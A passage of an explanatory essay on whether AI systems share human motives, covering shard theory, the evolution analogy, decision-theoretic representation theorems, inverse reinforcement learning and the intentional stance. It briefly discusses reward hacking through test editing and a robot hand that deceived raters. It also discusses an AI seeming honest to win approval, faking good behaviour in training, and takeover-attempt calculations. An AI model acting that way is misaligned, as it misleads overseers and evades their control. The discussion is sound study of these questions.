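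The second claim fits the simple learning rule described earlier, in which the reward scaled changes to the policy but was never one of its inputs. The forecast is more open to dispute, and critics say it covers only some algorithms. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, searches for the moves most likely to win, which is what its training rewards. Critics also cite reward hacking, in which a language model finds a way to score well without doing the task, as evidence that such models do pursue reward. However, this behaviour has several possible explanations. A model that edits a test so that its faulty code passes might be pursuing the reward, trying to make the test pass, or just repeating a habit that was rewarded in training.

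### What the theory explains

Shard theory accounts for some behaviour that is puzzling if people have one fixed utility function. Some shoppers avoid the sweets aisle so that they won't be tempted. A shopper who maximised a fixed function of health and sweetness would walk down the aisle and either buy sweets or not. On Turner and Pope's account, seeing sweets would activate the shard that steers the shopper towards them, so other shards steer the shopper away in advance. Most people would also ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. Turner and Pope's explanation is that people have mostly been rewarded for helping children who were in front of them.

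*Shard Theory* (2022), an overview by another researcher working on the theory, adds the case of a student who turns down the best law school that accepts her. Attending would bring money that helps with her other aims, but she dislikes her own egotism and expects the school to make it worse. Omohundro's argument also predicts that agents will protect their goals, but his agent protects a single utility function, whereas this student protects some of her values against another. The overview treats shards as the form that a utility function takes in a limited brain. If they bargained perfectly, the person would behave roughly like a utility maximiser. With poor bargaining, someone may alternate between avoiding bars and drinking heavily.

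These explanations are weak evidence because everyone knew about the behaviour before the theory existed. Turner and Pope also found an experiment on pigeons that seems to conflict with their account of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. *Shard Theory* reports another problem, which is that people get better with age at working out which past actions were mistakes, but the inborn reward circuits have no access to this improved understanding.

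Some readers objected that twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable, which suggests that genes do more than the theory allows. Turner replied that genes could affect how a part of the brain learns, or how well, without specifying what it learns. He noted that mathematical ability is also heritable, although evolution probably didn't hardcode it.

### From people to AI systems

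Turner and Pope argue for studying people because we know of only one process that reliably produces agents who care about things in the real world, reflect on their values, and at least sometimes care about each other, and it happens in millions of human childhoods. *Shard Theory* calls human beings the only existing generally intelligent agents that learn by reinforcement. It compares the cortex to a trained network that receives observations from the outside world and rewards from deeper in the brain. Anyone who argues that training of this kind can't produce decent values therefore has to explain why it did so in people.

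One critic answered that it works on people because they live among equals. Children get feedback from others who are hard to fool, but an advanced AI system might fool the people who rate it. The critic mentioned a robot hand that seemed to pick up an object but had only moved in front of the camera. Turner replied that the balance of power matters only through the rewards that actually occur. He added that a mistaken reward need not strengthen a tendency to deceive, because the processes that led to it may not have involved deception. Developers still have a difficult job, because raters who can't tell good work from a convincing imitation will reward both.

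Shard theory doesn't predict that AI systems will have the same values as people. *Shard Theory* describes a possible system with some human values "alongside a lot of other random alien nonsense shards", and expresses the hope that the human ones would bargain on our behalf as the system became more intelligent. It also says the research programme will probably fail, though rival theories have little support either.

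### Evolution or childhood

A rival comparison likens AI training to natural selection. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an animal's genes are passed on through its own offspring and those of its relatives. This was in effect the only thing our ancestors were selected for, but hardly anyone wants it for its own sake. People want sex and sweet food, which used to go along with it. Contraception and artificial sweeteners now let them have both without any gain in fitness.

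Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to predict what AI systems will want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) reconstructs their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. In his reconstruction, anything like current methods will produce AI systems with a messy mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. Such a system would most prefer a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligent one could take over and create it.

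Pope had already argued, in a 2022 essay called *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, that learning within a lifetime is a better comparison. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) The two comparisons match up the parts differently:

| | Evolution | Lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Natural selection | The brain's prediction and reward systems |
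| What training changes | Genes | Connections in one brain |
| What training favours | Genetic fitness | Accurate predictions, and rewards such as the taste of sugar |
| Result | People who don't value fitness | People who value juice and friends |

Pope's case depends on what natural selection and gradient descent each change. Natural selection affected people's values only indirectly, by changing the genes that set up the brain's way of learning and its reward circuits. Each person then acquired values through experience. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce an AI system's behaviour, much as learning adjusts the connections in a brain. No circuit in a baby's brain detects genetic fitness, so people were never rewarded for fitness itself as they learned. People who use contraception are pursuing things that did bring them rewards.

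Carlsmith points out another difference. Natural selection could not have made people want genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness in pretraining, before developers reward it for being honest or helpful. It may understand honesty without caring about it, but later training can at least use a concept the model already has.

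Both sides argue from a similarity between learning processes. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that natural selection and gradient descent both keep whatever scores well, without anyone choosing the resulting drives. Pope emphasizes that brains and artificial networks both learn through many small changes to their own connections. Both similarities are real, so neither side can refute the other by pointing to its own.

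On either comparison, a developer who rewards honest answers could end up with a system that values something else. The baby's circuit rewarded sugar, and she came to value pouches of juice. If someone had designed the circuit to make her value sugar, the result would have been slightly different from what they intended. The disagreement is over how large the difference would be in an AI system. To settle that, researchers would need to know what causes it. They could, for example, change the learning rule or the reward in an artificial network and see what it then pursues.

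### The same learning with different drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, accepts much of shard theory's picture of the brain, and Turner and Pope credit him with a version of their first assumption. But he doesn't think a shared way of learning is enough to produce shared motives. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, he divides the brain into a system that learns from experience and can learn almost anything, and a mostly hardwired system that supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning.

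Suppose we changed only the baby's inborn circuit, so that it rewarded bitter tastes. She would go through the same stages, from reflex to planning, but might end up valuing black coffee. An AI system could differ from us far more than that. Byrnes writes about a hypothetical brain-like AGI with a learning algorithm similar to that of the human cortex. Its programmers could write any reward function they liked. He expects them to give such systems drives unlike any that humans have, unless they make a great effort to develop and follow safer practices.

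Byrnes notes that the strength of social drives differs widely among sociopaths, autistic people and neurotypical people, yet people in all three groups can be intelligent and achieve difficult goals. If so, a system could be highly capable without anything like ordinary human sympathy.

In July 2026, Byrnes published notes on whether programmers could make a brain-like AGI safer by giving it some human social drives. He concentrates on two, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when other people feel good. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes explains that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If one seems happy, the other feels good too, and so comes to want the first person to like him and what he is doing.

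Byrnes thinks a very powerful system with only Sympathy Reward would be disastrous, because it would try to maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and putting them on heroin drips. Approval Reward works against this, because people who care what others think of them tend to take pride in following social norms and respecting other people's wishes.

But wanting a person's approval could also teach an AI system the wrong lesson. The system will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the person reacts to how honest it seems. Byrnes sees more promise in an indirect route. Someone who hates confusion and loves understanding things may come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being clear and honest herself. He is unsure how this works in people, and whether it would remain stable in an AI system.

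Even an exact copy of human drives might not lead to human values. Byrnes points out that human social drives have always operated at human speed, in people who grow up in human bodies and cultures and usually live among others with roughly similar power. He also considers whether human decency depends on some small chance of getting caught, in which case it might disappear in a system that nobody could catch. He tentatively concludes that a motive such as pride in one's honesty can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only in certain conditions.

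Turner could agree with most of this. He also says that developers need to find good rewards, and shard theorists want to work out which rewards lead to which values. The objection therefore counts mainly against inferring shared values from a shared learning algorithm alone. It also applies less directly to language models. In another post from July 2026, Byrnes argued that these models still rely mostly on imitative learning rather than reinforcement learning. Any human-like motives they have may come from the human text they imitate, however much their learning resembles ours.

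### Whether safe AI needs human-like motives

Carlsmith argues that AI systems could be safe without having motives like ours. If he is right, it matters less which comparison is correct. He wrote his essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and says he speaks only for himself.

He isn't convinced that AI systems will have very strange motives. When current models misbehave, they mostly seem to be pursuing goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He also complains that some pessimists count every bad incident as evidence that AI is hard to make safe, but don't count the many cases of good behaviour as evidence against this. Still, he thinks it quite plausible that fully understanding these systems would reveal alien motives, and he calls some of their written reasoning creepy. He therefore considers what would follow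 if Yudkowsky and Soares were right about this.

Carlsmith thinks their argument depends on an older idea, that an AI system's values have to be exactly right. If a system pursues some long-term outcome with enormous power, even a small error in its values could lead to a worthless world. He accepts this, but thinks developers should aim for the less ambitious goal of building systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over. He notes that a system with exactly the right long-term values might still take over, because power would help it achieve them.

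Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and will therefore always have a use for more resources. Carlsmith replies that this gives the system a reason to seize power, but that other considerations might outweigh it. Suppose that a system values the power at 10 and has a 20 percent chance of getting it. Failure has a value of −5, and the system's aversion to going rogue subtracts 3 whether or not it succeeds. The expected value of trying is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 3 = −5, so it won't try. If the chance of success were 99 percent, the expected value would be 6.85, so it would try. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a takeover attempt would have almost no downside for the system. That may be wrong for the moderately capable systems he is most concerned with, especially if developers restrict what those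 systems can do.

Much then depends on the aversion to going rogue. Carlsmith wants AI systems to reject certain actions the way an honest person rejects lying. Such a person will refuse to lie now even if she expects that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies she tells, or the number in the world.

This kind of motive might not need to match the human one exactly. Carlsmith imagines one system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second system will behave differently in some possible situations, but those may never arise, or the differences may do no harm. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes no person would make when someone deliberately alters a picture to confuse them, but they can still recognise cats reliably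 enough in pictures unlike the ones they trained on.

Carlsmith acknowledges several limits to the comparison. Losing control of a powerful AI system is a much bigger problem than misclassifying a cat, so the standard of reliability has to be far higher. A system that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying, or may decide that the stakes justify an exception. A system might also mislead its developers by behaving well in training. Alien motives make all of this harder to predict. Carlsmith says relying on such motives to restrain systems smarter than people seems extremely dangerous, and he hopes earlier systems can help researchers find a better approach.

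When Carlsmith gave a talk on the essay, an audience member argued that an image classifier only responds to the pictures it receives, while a more capable system may search through a vast number of options and find the rare ones where honesty and schmonesty differ. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason to worry, but he thinks the risk is smaller for a system that only rules out dishonest actions than for one that looks for the most honest action.

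## The view that the formalisms only describe behaviour

Instrumental convergence and shard theory both make claims about what steers a system from within, but many economists use utility functions without making any such claim. On their as-if reading, a utility function summarises a pattern in someone's choices and need not correspond to anything in that person's head. On the opposing realist reading, utilities and probabilities describe mental states that cause choices. If the as-if reading is right, a utility function that fits both a person and an AI system shows that the two choose in similar patterns, but not whether the AI system wants anything.

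### The billiard player

In 1948, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility an as-if reading. They claimed that people choose whether to buy insurance or a lottery ticket as if they had worked out the expected utilities, not that people actually do the calculation. They wanted to judge the theory by how well it accounted for those choices, so it would not count against the theory if people denied calculating or if psychologists could find no sign that they did.

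Friedman extended the idea to the rest of economics in 1953. His best-known example, which the economics website Evonomics reprints, is an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots by assuming that he judges every angle exactly, knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, and does the calculations instantly. Nobody thinks he does this, but Friedman trusted the prediction because a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert. In the same essay, he suggested that leaves grow on a tree as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could.

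Modelling a system as if it were maximizing something can predict the behaviour of both a billiard player, who wants to sink the ball, and a leaf, which wants nothing. We therefore can't infer from the method's success whether a system has goals.

Behavioural economists disliked this indifference to causes. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein wrote in 2004 that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the causes of behaviour. They and their colleagues thought prospect theory did better than expected utility because its psychology was more realistic. In 2010, Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer replied that behavioural economics relies on as-if arguments too. A person who actually used prospect theory to choose would have to convert every probability into a decision weight, multiply it by a value, and add up the results. Prospect theory's better fit to people's choices doesn't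 show that people make these calculations.

### Shoppers who choose at random

According to the law of demand, people buy less of a good when its price rises. The textbook explanation is that shoppers pick the combination of goods they like best among those they can afford. In 1962, the economist Gary Becker derived the same law for shoppers who choose irrationally, showing that some economic regularities can be explained with few assumptions about psychology.

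Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on apples and bread, and she divides it at random, with every split equally likely. On average she spends $6 on apples, which buys six at $1 each but only three at $2. Her average demand for apples falls as the price rises, although she has no preference between apples and bread. Becker also considered shoppers who buy whatever they bought last time. When the price goes up, some can no longer afford their usual basket and have to cut back.

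Peck (2006) generalised the random case, showing that average demand slopes downwards whatever the probability distribution of the random choices, and whether or not the shoppers receive compensation for lost purchasing power.

The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really eliminated rationality. Part of his complaint, according to Langlois's *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (2009), was that Becker's consumers take prices as given. This is a fair objection to Becker's account of markets, since someone has to set the prices, but it doesn't let us infer from a falling demand curve that the shoppers prefer one thing to another. If an AI purchasing agent with a fixed budget bought less of whatever became more expensive, we could infer nothing from that alone about what it wanted.

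Becker's result concerns averages, but individual records contain more information. The random shopper might buy two apples on Monday and eleven on Tuesday at the same price, which someone with stable tastes would be unlikely to do. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that test rational choice against random choice. With enough choices from one person, researchers can often rule out the random account, but they still have to decide what consistent choices reveal about the chooser.

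### What a preference is

Economists who favour the as-if reading usually equate preferences with choices. For them, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means that she chooses tea, or would choose it if she had both options. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended the realist reading in 2016, arguing that the behavioural reading confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Physicists know about electrons only through their effects, but they don't take "electron" to be shorthand for marks on a detector. In the same way, choices can be evidence for preferences that exist in the mind.

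The realist still needs the kind of evidence that we have for electrons. Physicists measured the electron's charge and mass in several independent ways and got matching results, whereas a utility function fitted to one set of choices is supported only by those choices. To treat it as a real state, we would want it to predict something else as well, such as how long the person takes to decide or what happens in her brain.

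Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading without doubting that people have minds. She notes that people choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation, or after careful calculation. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates. If the choices are consistent enough, the same mathematics describes them in all these cases, and a theorist need not specify the psychology behind them.

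That generality is useful to economists, but it weakens the argument from shared mathematics to shared motives. The theory fits both a pigeon and a person because it leaves out how each makes decisions, so the fit can't show that they decide in the same way.

Thoma's main argument is that the preferences in decision theory are so specific that people often don't have them, even when they choose deliberately and for good reasons. We might explain why someone drank from a mug by saying that she wanted coffee and thought there was coffee in it. In decision theory, her preferences are over outcomes such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma argues that people instead have a few broader desires, which a theorist can try to infer from the pattern of their choices. On this view, a person can have real motives even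 though her utility function only summarises her choices.

Thoma's one concession to the realist is that the theorist has to describe the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs. If someone picks up a mug of tea thinking it is coffee, a theorist who records only that she chose tea will find her inconsistent when she turns down tea the next day. So even a purely behavioural account needs some information about how a person or AI system represents the situation.

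Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how agents behave, but that we can't do without the behaviouristic one when we use the theory to work out how they ought to choose. Whether an AI system has human-like motives is a descriptive question, so his argument favours the mentalistic reading here. That gives us a reason to look for mental states when we explain a system's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the system has them.

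### What the representation theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Besides completeness, transitivity and independence, it assumes that a person's preferences are continuous, meaning roughly that a change in the probabilities can make up for any outcome, however good or bad. If her preferences meet these conditions, some utility function gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another exactly when she prefers the first to the second.

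Suppose she is indifferent between a week at a lake and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of a week by the sea and a 40 percent chance of staying at home. If we give home a utility of 0 and the sea a utility of 1, the lake must get 0.6. We could equally give home 20 and the sea 70, and then the lake would get 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. In general, if a function u represents her preferences, so does any function of this form:

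u′ = a × u + b, where a is positive

Under the expected utility rule, two utility functions represent the same preferences only if they differ at most in their zero and unit. Both are conventions, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The relative spacing of the utilities stays fixed, so if the utility of the lake is 60 percent of the way from that of home to that of the sea on one scale, it is 60 percent of the way on all of them.

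As a result, the theorem gives no meaning to the claim that one person wants the week by the sea more than another. The same is true of a person and an AI system. If an AI system made the same choices among these lotteries as a person, the same numbers would fit both sets of choices, but we couldn't conclude from them that the system cared about the sea as strongly as the person did, or that it cared at all.

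Savage's theorem of 1954 does not require known probabilities. An act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, a probability function and a utility function together represent those preferences. The utility function can vary in the same ways as before, but the probability function is unique. Suppose she would rather win a prize if tomorrow is dry than the same prize if it rains. Savage's method then gives dry weather the higher probability.

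The theorem shows that only one probability function fits her preferences, assuming that she maximises expected utility and that each consequence is worth the same to her in every state. It doesn't show that either assumption is true.

### Replacing 0.3 with 3.7

The philosopher Lyle Zynda examined the first condition in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). Zynda pointed out that preferences that fit expected utility theory also fit descriptions in which the person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

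Take a street seller who has to choose between umbrellas and ice cream. We describe her as giving rain a probability of 0.3, with the following utilities:

| | Rain (p = 0.3) | Dry (p = 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 8 | 5.6 |

She sells ice cream. Now replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that 0.3 becomes 3.7 and 0.7 becomes 7.3. To keep her choices the same, we also have to change the rule. In place of p × u, the new rule takes b × u − u for each possible outcome and adds up the results:

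Umbrellas: (3.7 × 10 − 10) + (7.3 × 2 − 2) = 39.6

Ice cream: (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × 8 − 8) = 50.4

Both totals are nine times the expected utility, because subtracting u cancels the 1 that the formula added to the probability. The same holds for any other act, so the two descriptions agree on every choice she could make. But the new numbers are not probabilities. An impossible event gets 1, a certain event gets 10, and the numbers for rain and dry weather add up to 11. If we take both descriptions at face value, her beliefs obey the laws of probability under the first but break them under the second.

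One can object that the second description only changes the scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* develops this objection by comparing belief with length. We normally add lengths, so planks of 1 and 2 metres laid end to end measure 3 metres. But we could represent a length of m metres as 10 to the power m. The planks would then have values of 10 and 100, which we would multiply to get 1,000 for the pair. The planks stay the same, and so does the seller when we write 3.7 and adjust the rule to match. Philosophers who treat the two descriptions as rivals, such as Alan Hájek, seem to assume that a state of belief has only one correct numerical representation.

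This objection succeeds against the example, but the same paper describes a case that it doesn't cover. Suppose the seller gives rain a probability of 0.6, and what she earns matters half as much to her when it rains and 1.75 times as much when it is dry. Umbrellas then score 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.4, and ice cream scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 14 = 5.6. These are the original totals, and her choices again match the first seller's in every case. But she thinks rain is more likely than not, while the first seller thought the opposite, and no change of scale turns one belief into the other. The paper therefore counts the two as psychologically different, and we can't tell from her choices alone which she is. We could ask her whether she expects rain, though her answer would be a different kind of evidence.

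According to Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, Zynda's own proposal was to treat as real only what every representation has in common. The seller thinks dry weather is more likely than rain on both the original scale and the 9p + 1 scale, so this belief would count as real. How much more likely she thinks it is would come from the scale we picked.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, answer that this view gives up too much, because it would make no sense to say that one person is more confident than another, or that someone thinks one thing much more likely than another. They imagine being offered a prize for picking the truer of two claims. Choosing between the claims that 2 + 2 = 4 and that George W. Bush is an alien takes no thought, but choosing between the claims that Bush is an alien and that Dick Cheney is takes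 a little longer. The difference in time suggests that people's beliefs differ in degree as well as in order. A list of people's final choices would leave out this evidence, since it comes from how long they take to choose.

### Holmes with Moriarty's mind

Meacham and Weisberg argue more broadly against using representation theorems as a foundation for decision theory. Some philosophers use the theorems to say what degrees of belief and utilities are. Meacham and Weisberg object that the theorems show only how we can represent an agent. For example, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, even though it is not a human teller.

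They use Sherlock Holmes to illustrate the gap. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility, and his preferences favour keeping Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants Adler in danger but still acts to protect her. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, although these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

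If no real person could be in such a state, that must be because a law of psychology, or the meaning of "desire", connects wanting with acting. That connection is a further premise, which the theorem doesn't supply. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the available premises are either poorly supported or uninteresting.

One option is to claim that real people do maximise expected utility, and that the theorem describes their actual beliefs and desires. The Allais choices count against this, and Meacham and Weisberg also cite shoppers who will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say that such shoppers get a special pleasure from a large percentage discount. But if we say this kind of thing whenever someone seems irrational, "utility" comes to include every impulse and bias, and the claim that people maximise it has very little content.

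A more cautious claim is that people come close to maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as cumulative prospect theory, come closer. An even more cautious claim is that the theorem would describe people's minds if their preferences obeyed the axioms. Nobody has evidence for this, since people's preferences don't obey them. The remaining option is to define "utility" as whatever the theorem delivers. This definition can't be false, but under it most people have no utilities, and we still need a reason to connect the defined term with what anyone wants.

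Other philosophers use the theorems to argue that we ought to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg find the same gap in this argument. Suppose that drinking a whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he pours it down the sink. If his behaviour as a whole matches that of some puritan who maximises expected utility, he still satisfies every axiom. The axioms require only that some utility function fit his behaviour, whether or not it reflects his own desires.

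Meacham and Weisberg think that belief and desire are ideas from everyday psychology, and that only serious empirical work can show how they operate and whether they can be represented by numbers, so they are not defending the as-if reading. Their argument applies differently to AI systems. They dismissed agents who obey the axioms as too remote for psychology to study, but some language models now come very close to maximising expected monetary value when they choose among gambles, so agents of roughly this kind may soon be open to study. The mismatch between the axioms and actual behaviour would then be a smaller problem, but the gap that the Holmes example exposes would remain the same.

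### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

AI researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to infer goals from behaviour automatically. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, often a human expert's, and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. A developer might use it to teach a car to drive like a careful person without writing down everything careful driving involves.

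In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the mathematics of inferring rewards from behaviour and noted that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a robot always goes to its charging dock. A reward of 1 for being at the dock explains this, and so does a reward of 100. A reward of 0 everywhere explains it too, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that made the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives, and favoured small rewards over large ones. These criteria are sensible, but the behaviour itself doesn't show that the reward function they select is correct.

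Less trivial reward functions can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and a corridor leads to the dock. We add a reward of 4.5 for entering the corridor and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. If the robot leaves on the next step, the penalty is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at the moment of entry, which cancels the reward. A further penalty of 0.5 for each extra step in the corridor ensures that the robot gains nothing by waiting there. The best policy is the same with or without these additions, but someone who recovered the reward function that includes them might conclude that the robot enjoys being in corridors.

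In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions would remain possible even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. They also showed that the remaining ambiguity can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to go north, and ends up half the time in the kitchen and half the time in the hall. A reward of 2 in either room gives this action the same average reward as 4 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, so both reward functions fit the robot's behaviour equally well. If someone dries the floor and the robot now always reaches the hall, going north is worth 2 under the first reward function and 0 under the second, which leads to different predictions about what the robot will do.

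### Tea, coffee and mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed agent was choosing well. People make mistakes, so a system that learns what people want has to distinguish their goals from their errors. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to do this, even if the system favours simpler explanations.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which says what the agent values, and a planner, which turns values into actions and may do so badly. Imagine an agent that always takes tea when it could have coffee. Three explanations fit:

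| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It likes tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher value |
| It likes coffee and always chooses badly | 0 | 1 | Takes the drink with the lower value |
| It has a fixed habit and no preference | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values are |

Watching the agent for longer won't help us choose between the explanations, because all three predict tea every time. The second sounds absurd, but we can't reject it for being more complicated. A program for any of the three needs only a line or two, and changing "higher" to "lower" doesn't make it longer.

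Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. Adding a small, fixed amount of code to a program that produces an agent's behaviour turns it into an explanation in which the planner perfectly pursues the agent's values, perfectly works against them, or ignores them. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The true explanation of a human is probably more complicated, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes, so choosing explanations by simplicity alone would tend to lead away from the true one.

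An assistant would bring tea if it accepted the first explanation and coffee if it accepted the second. Similarly, the shoppers who cross town for cheap groceries but not for a cheap computer may care about percentages or may be making an error, and a helpful system should treat the two cases differently. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs premises about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that it can't get these from observing behaviour.

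### Looking inside the chooser

All these results limit what we can learn from an agent's choices, but someone with access to its program can learn more. Suppose an engineer opens the tea-drinking agent's program and finds a stored number for each drink and an instruction to take the drink with the larger number. She raises the number for coffee from 0 to 2, and the agent takes coffee. In the program with a fixed habit, changing the numbers has no effect, and she would have to rewrite the rule itself. Only the first agent was using a ranking to choose, although the two behaved identically until she intervened.

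It is harder to distinguish the agent that likes tea from the one that perversely avoids coffee. The second program stores 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and picks the drink with the smaller number. The engineer could call the number "liking" and say that the agent always chooses badly, or call it "dislike" and say that the agent chooses well. If the number does nothing except determine the choice, the two accounts describe the same mechanism in different words, much as 0.3 and 3.7 could describe the same belief.

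A person's internal state might show that her choices don't match what she values. Someone who always orders tea might do so because she once misread a menu, and be delighted whenever a waiter brings her coffee by mistake. We could then reasonably say that she likes coffee and has been choosing badly, but this assumes that her delight is a better guide to what she values than her orders are. Internal evidence removes much of the ambiguity, though someone still has to decide which internal states count as wanting something. Interpretivists would not look for such a state, because they think that having a goal is just behaving in a way that the goal explains well.

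Evidence from inside an AI system could also support Thoma's position. An engineer might find a state that represents finishing the task and affects what the system does in many different situations, but find no ranking of complete outcomes anywhere in the system. The system's utility function would then be only a summary, even though the system had something like a goal. The as-if reading of utilities is therefore compatible with AI systems having motives.

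### Whether the argument proves too much

If choices can't show that an AI system likes tea, they can't show that a human does either. But we know that some people like tea, so an argument that cast doubt on this would prove too much.

A strong version of the as-if view, which holds that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice, does have this problem. On this version, someone who orders tea by mistake for years prefers it by definition, and the waiter who sees her delight has learned nothing about her preferences. Economists can use "preference" this way, but people mean something else when they ask whether a machine wants something.

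The more modest version is only that a utility function fitted to choices doesn't show what is going on inside the chooser. It avoids the problem because we learn about other people's desires in other ways. We hear what they say, see their faces when they get what they asked for, and notice what they regret. We also know our own case, if imperfectly, and other people have bodies and brains like ours. These facts make some explanations of a person's choices much more likely than others, so we hardly ever consider that a friend might be perversely avoiding the drink she loves.

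Much of this evidence is missing or weaker for AI systems. A language model can write that it likes tea, but it may only be imitating its training text, so the statement is weaker evidence than the same statement from a friend. But engineers can examine and alter a model's internal states far more freely than anyone can examine or alter a person's brain.

The bare argument from shared mathematics relies on these other sources for its premise that people have certain motives. A utility function that fits an AI system equally well doesn't provide the same evidence about that system.

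## The view that fitting the pattern is what having a goal consists in

After the blow to his head, Sherlock Holmes supposedly wanted Irene Adler in danger but did everything he could to protect her. Interpretivists, also called interpretationists, doubt that this story makes sense. They think having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that those beliefs and desires explain well. On their view, if everything Holmes does makes sense as an effort to keep Adler safe, he wants her safe, and there is no further fact about what he really wants. If interpretivists are right, a formal model that fits an AI system well enough could show that the system has goals.

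### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the best-known version of the view in "True Believers" (1981). One could predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, from its program, or by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will choose a good move. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance, and it is the only practical one for someone playing against a strong computer. He held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires.

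One objection is that this view attributes goals to too many things. For example, we could correctly predict a lectern's behavior by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. Dennett answered that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the supposed desire doesn't help us predict anything new.

Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics alone. In his example, a woman answers the phone and asks her husband, who is bringing his boss to dinner, to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians could make the same prediction only by tracking an enormous number of particles, and he thought they would miss a pattern that is really there.

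In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett connected the reality of a pattern with compression. Data contain a pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item, even if the short description gets some items wrong. Suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 turns in a month, and 9,900 of them fit the claim that it is taking each parcel to its address by the shortest open route. That claim plus a list of the 100 exceptions is much shorter than a list of all the turns. Shah's twitching robot is different, because we can't write down its utility function without writing down its whole policy. Interpretivists can therefore deny that the twitching robot has goals, even though it maximises a utility function.

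On this view, if a simple utility function fits an AI system's choices and keeps predicting them in new situations, that is strong evidence that the system has goals, but not that those goals are human ones. The delivery robot would count as wanting to deliver parcels, and a program that calculates pi would count as wanting more digits. A good fit also doesn't show that a system reasons like a person, because the intentional stance doesn't specify how the system produces its behaviour.

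### Measuring how well a goal fits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The proposed utility function U gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Since the mouse makes mistakes, the prediction has to allow for them:

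P(action) = e^(β × U(action)) / (sum of e^(β × U) over all the actions)

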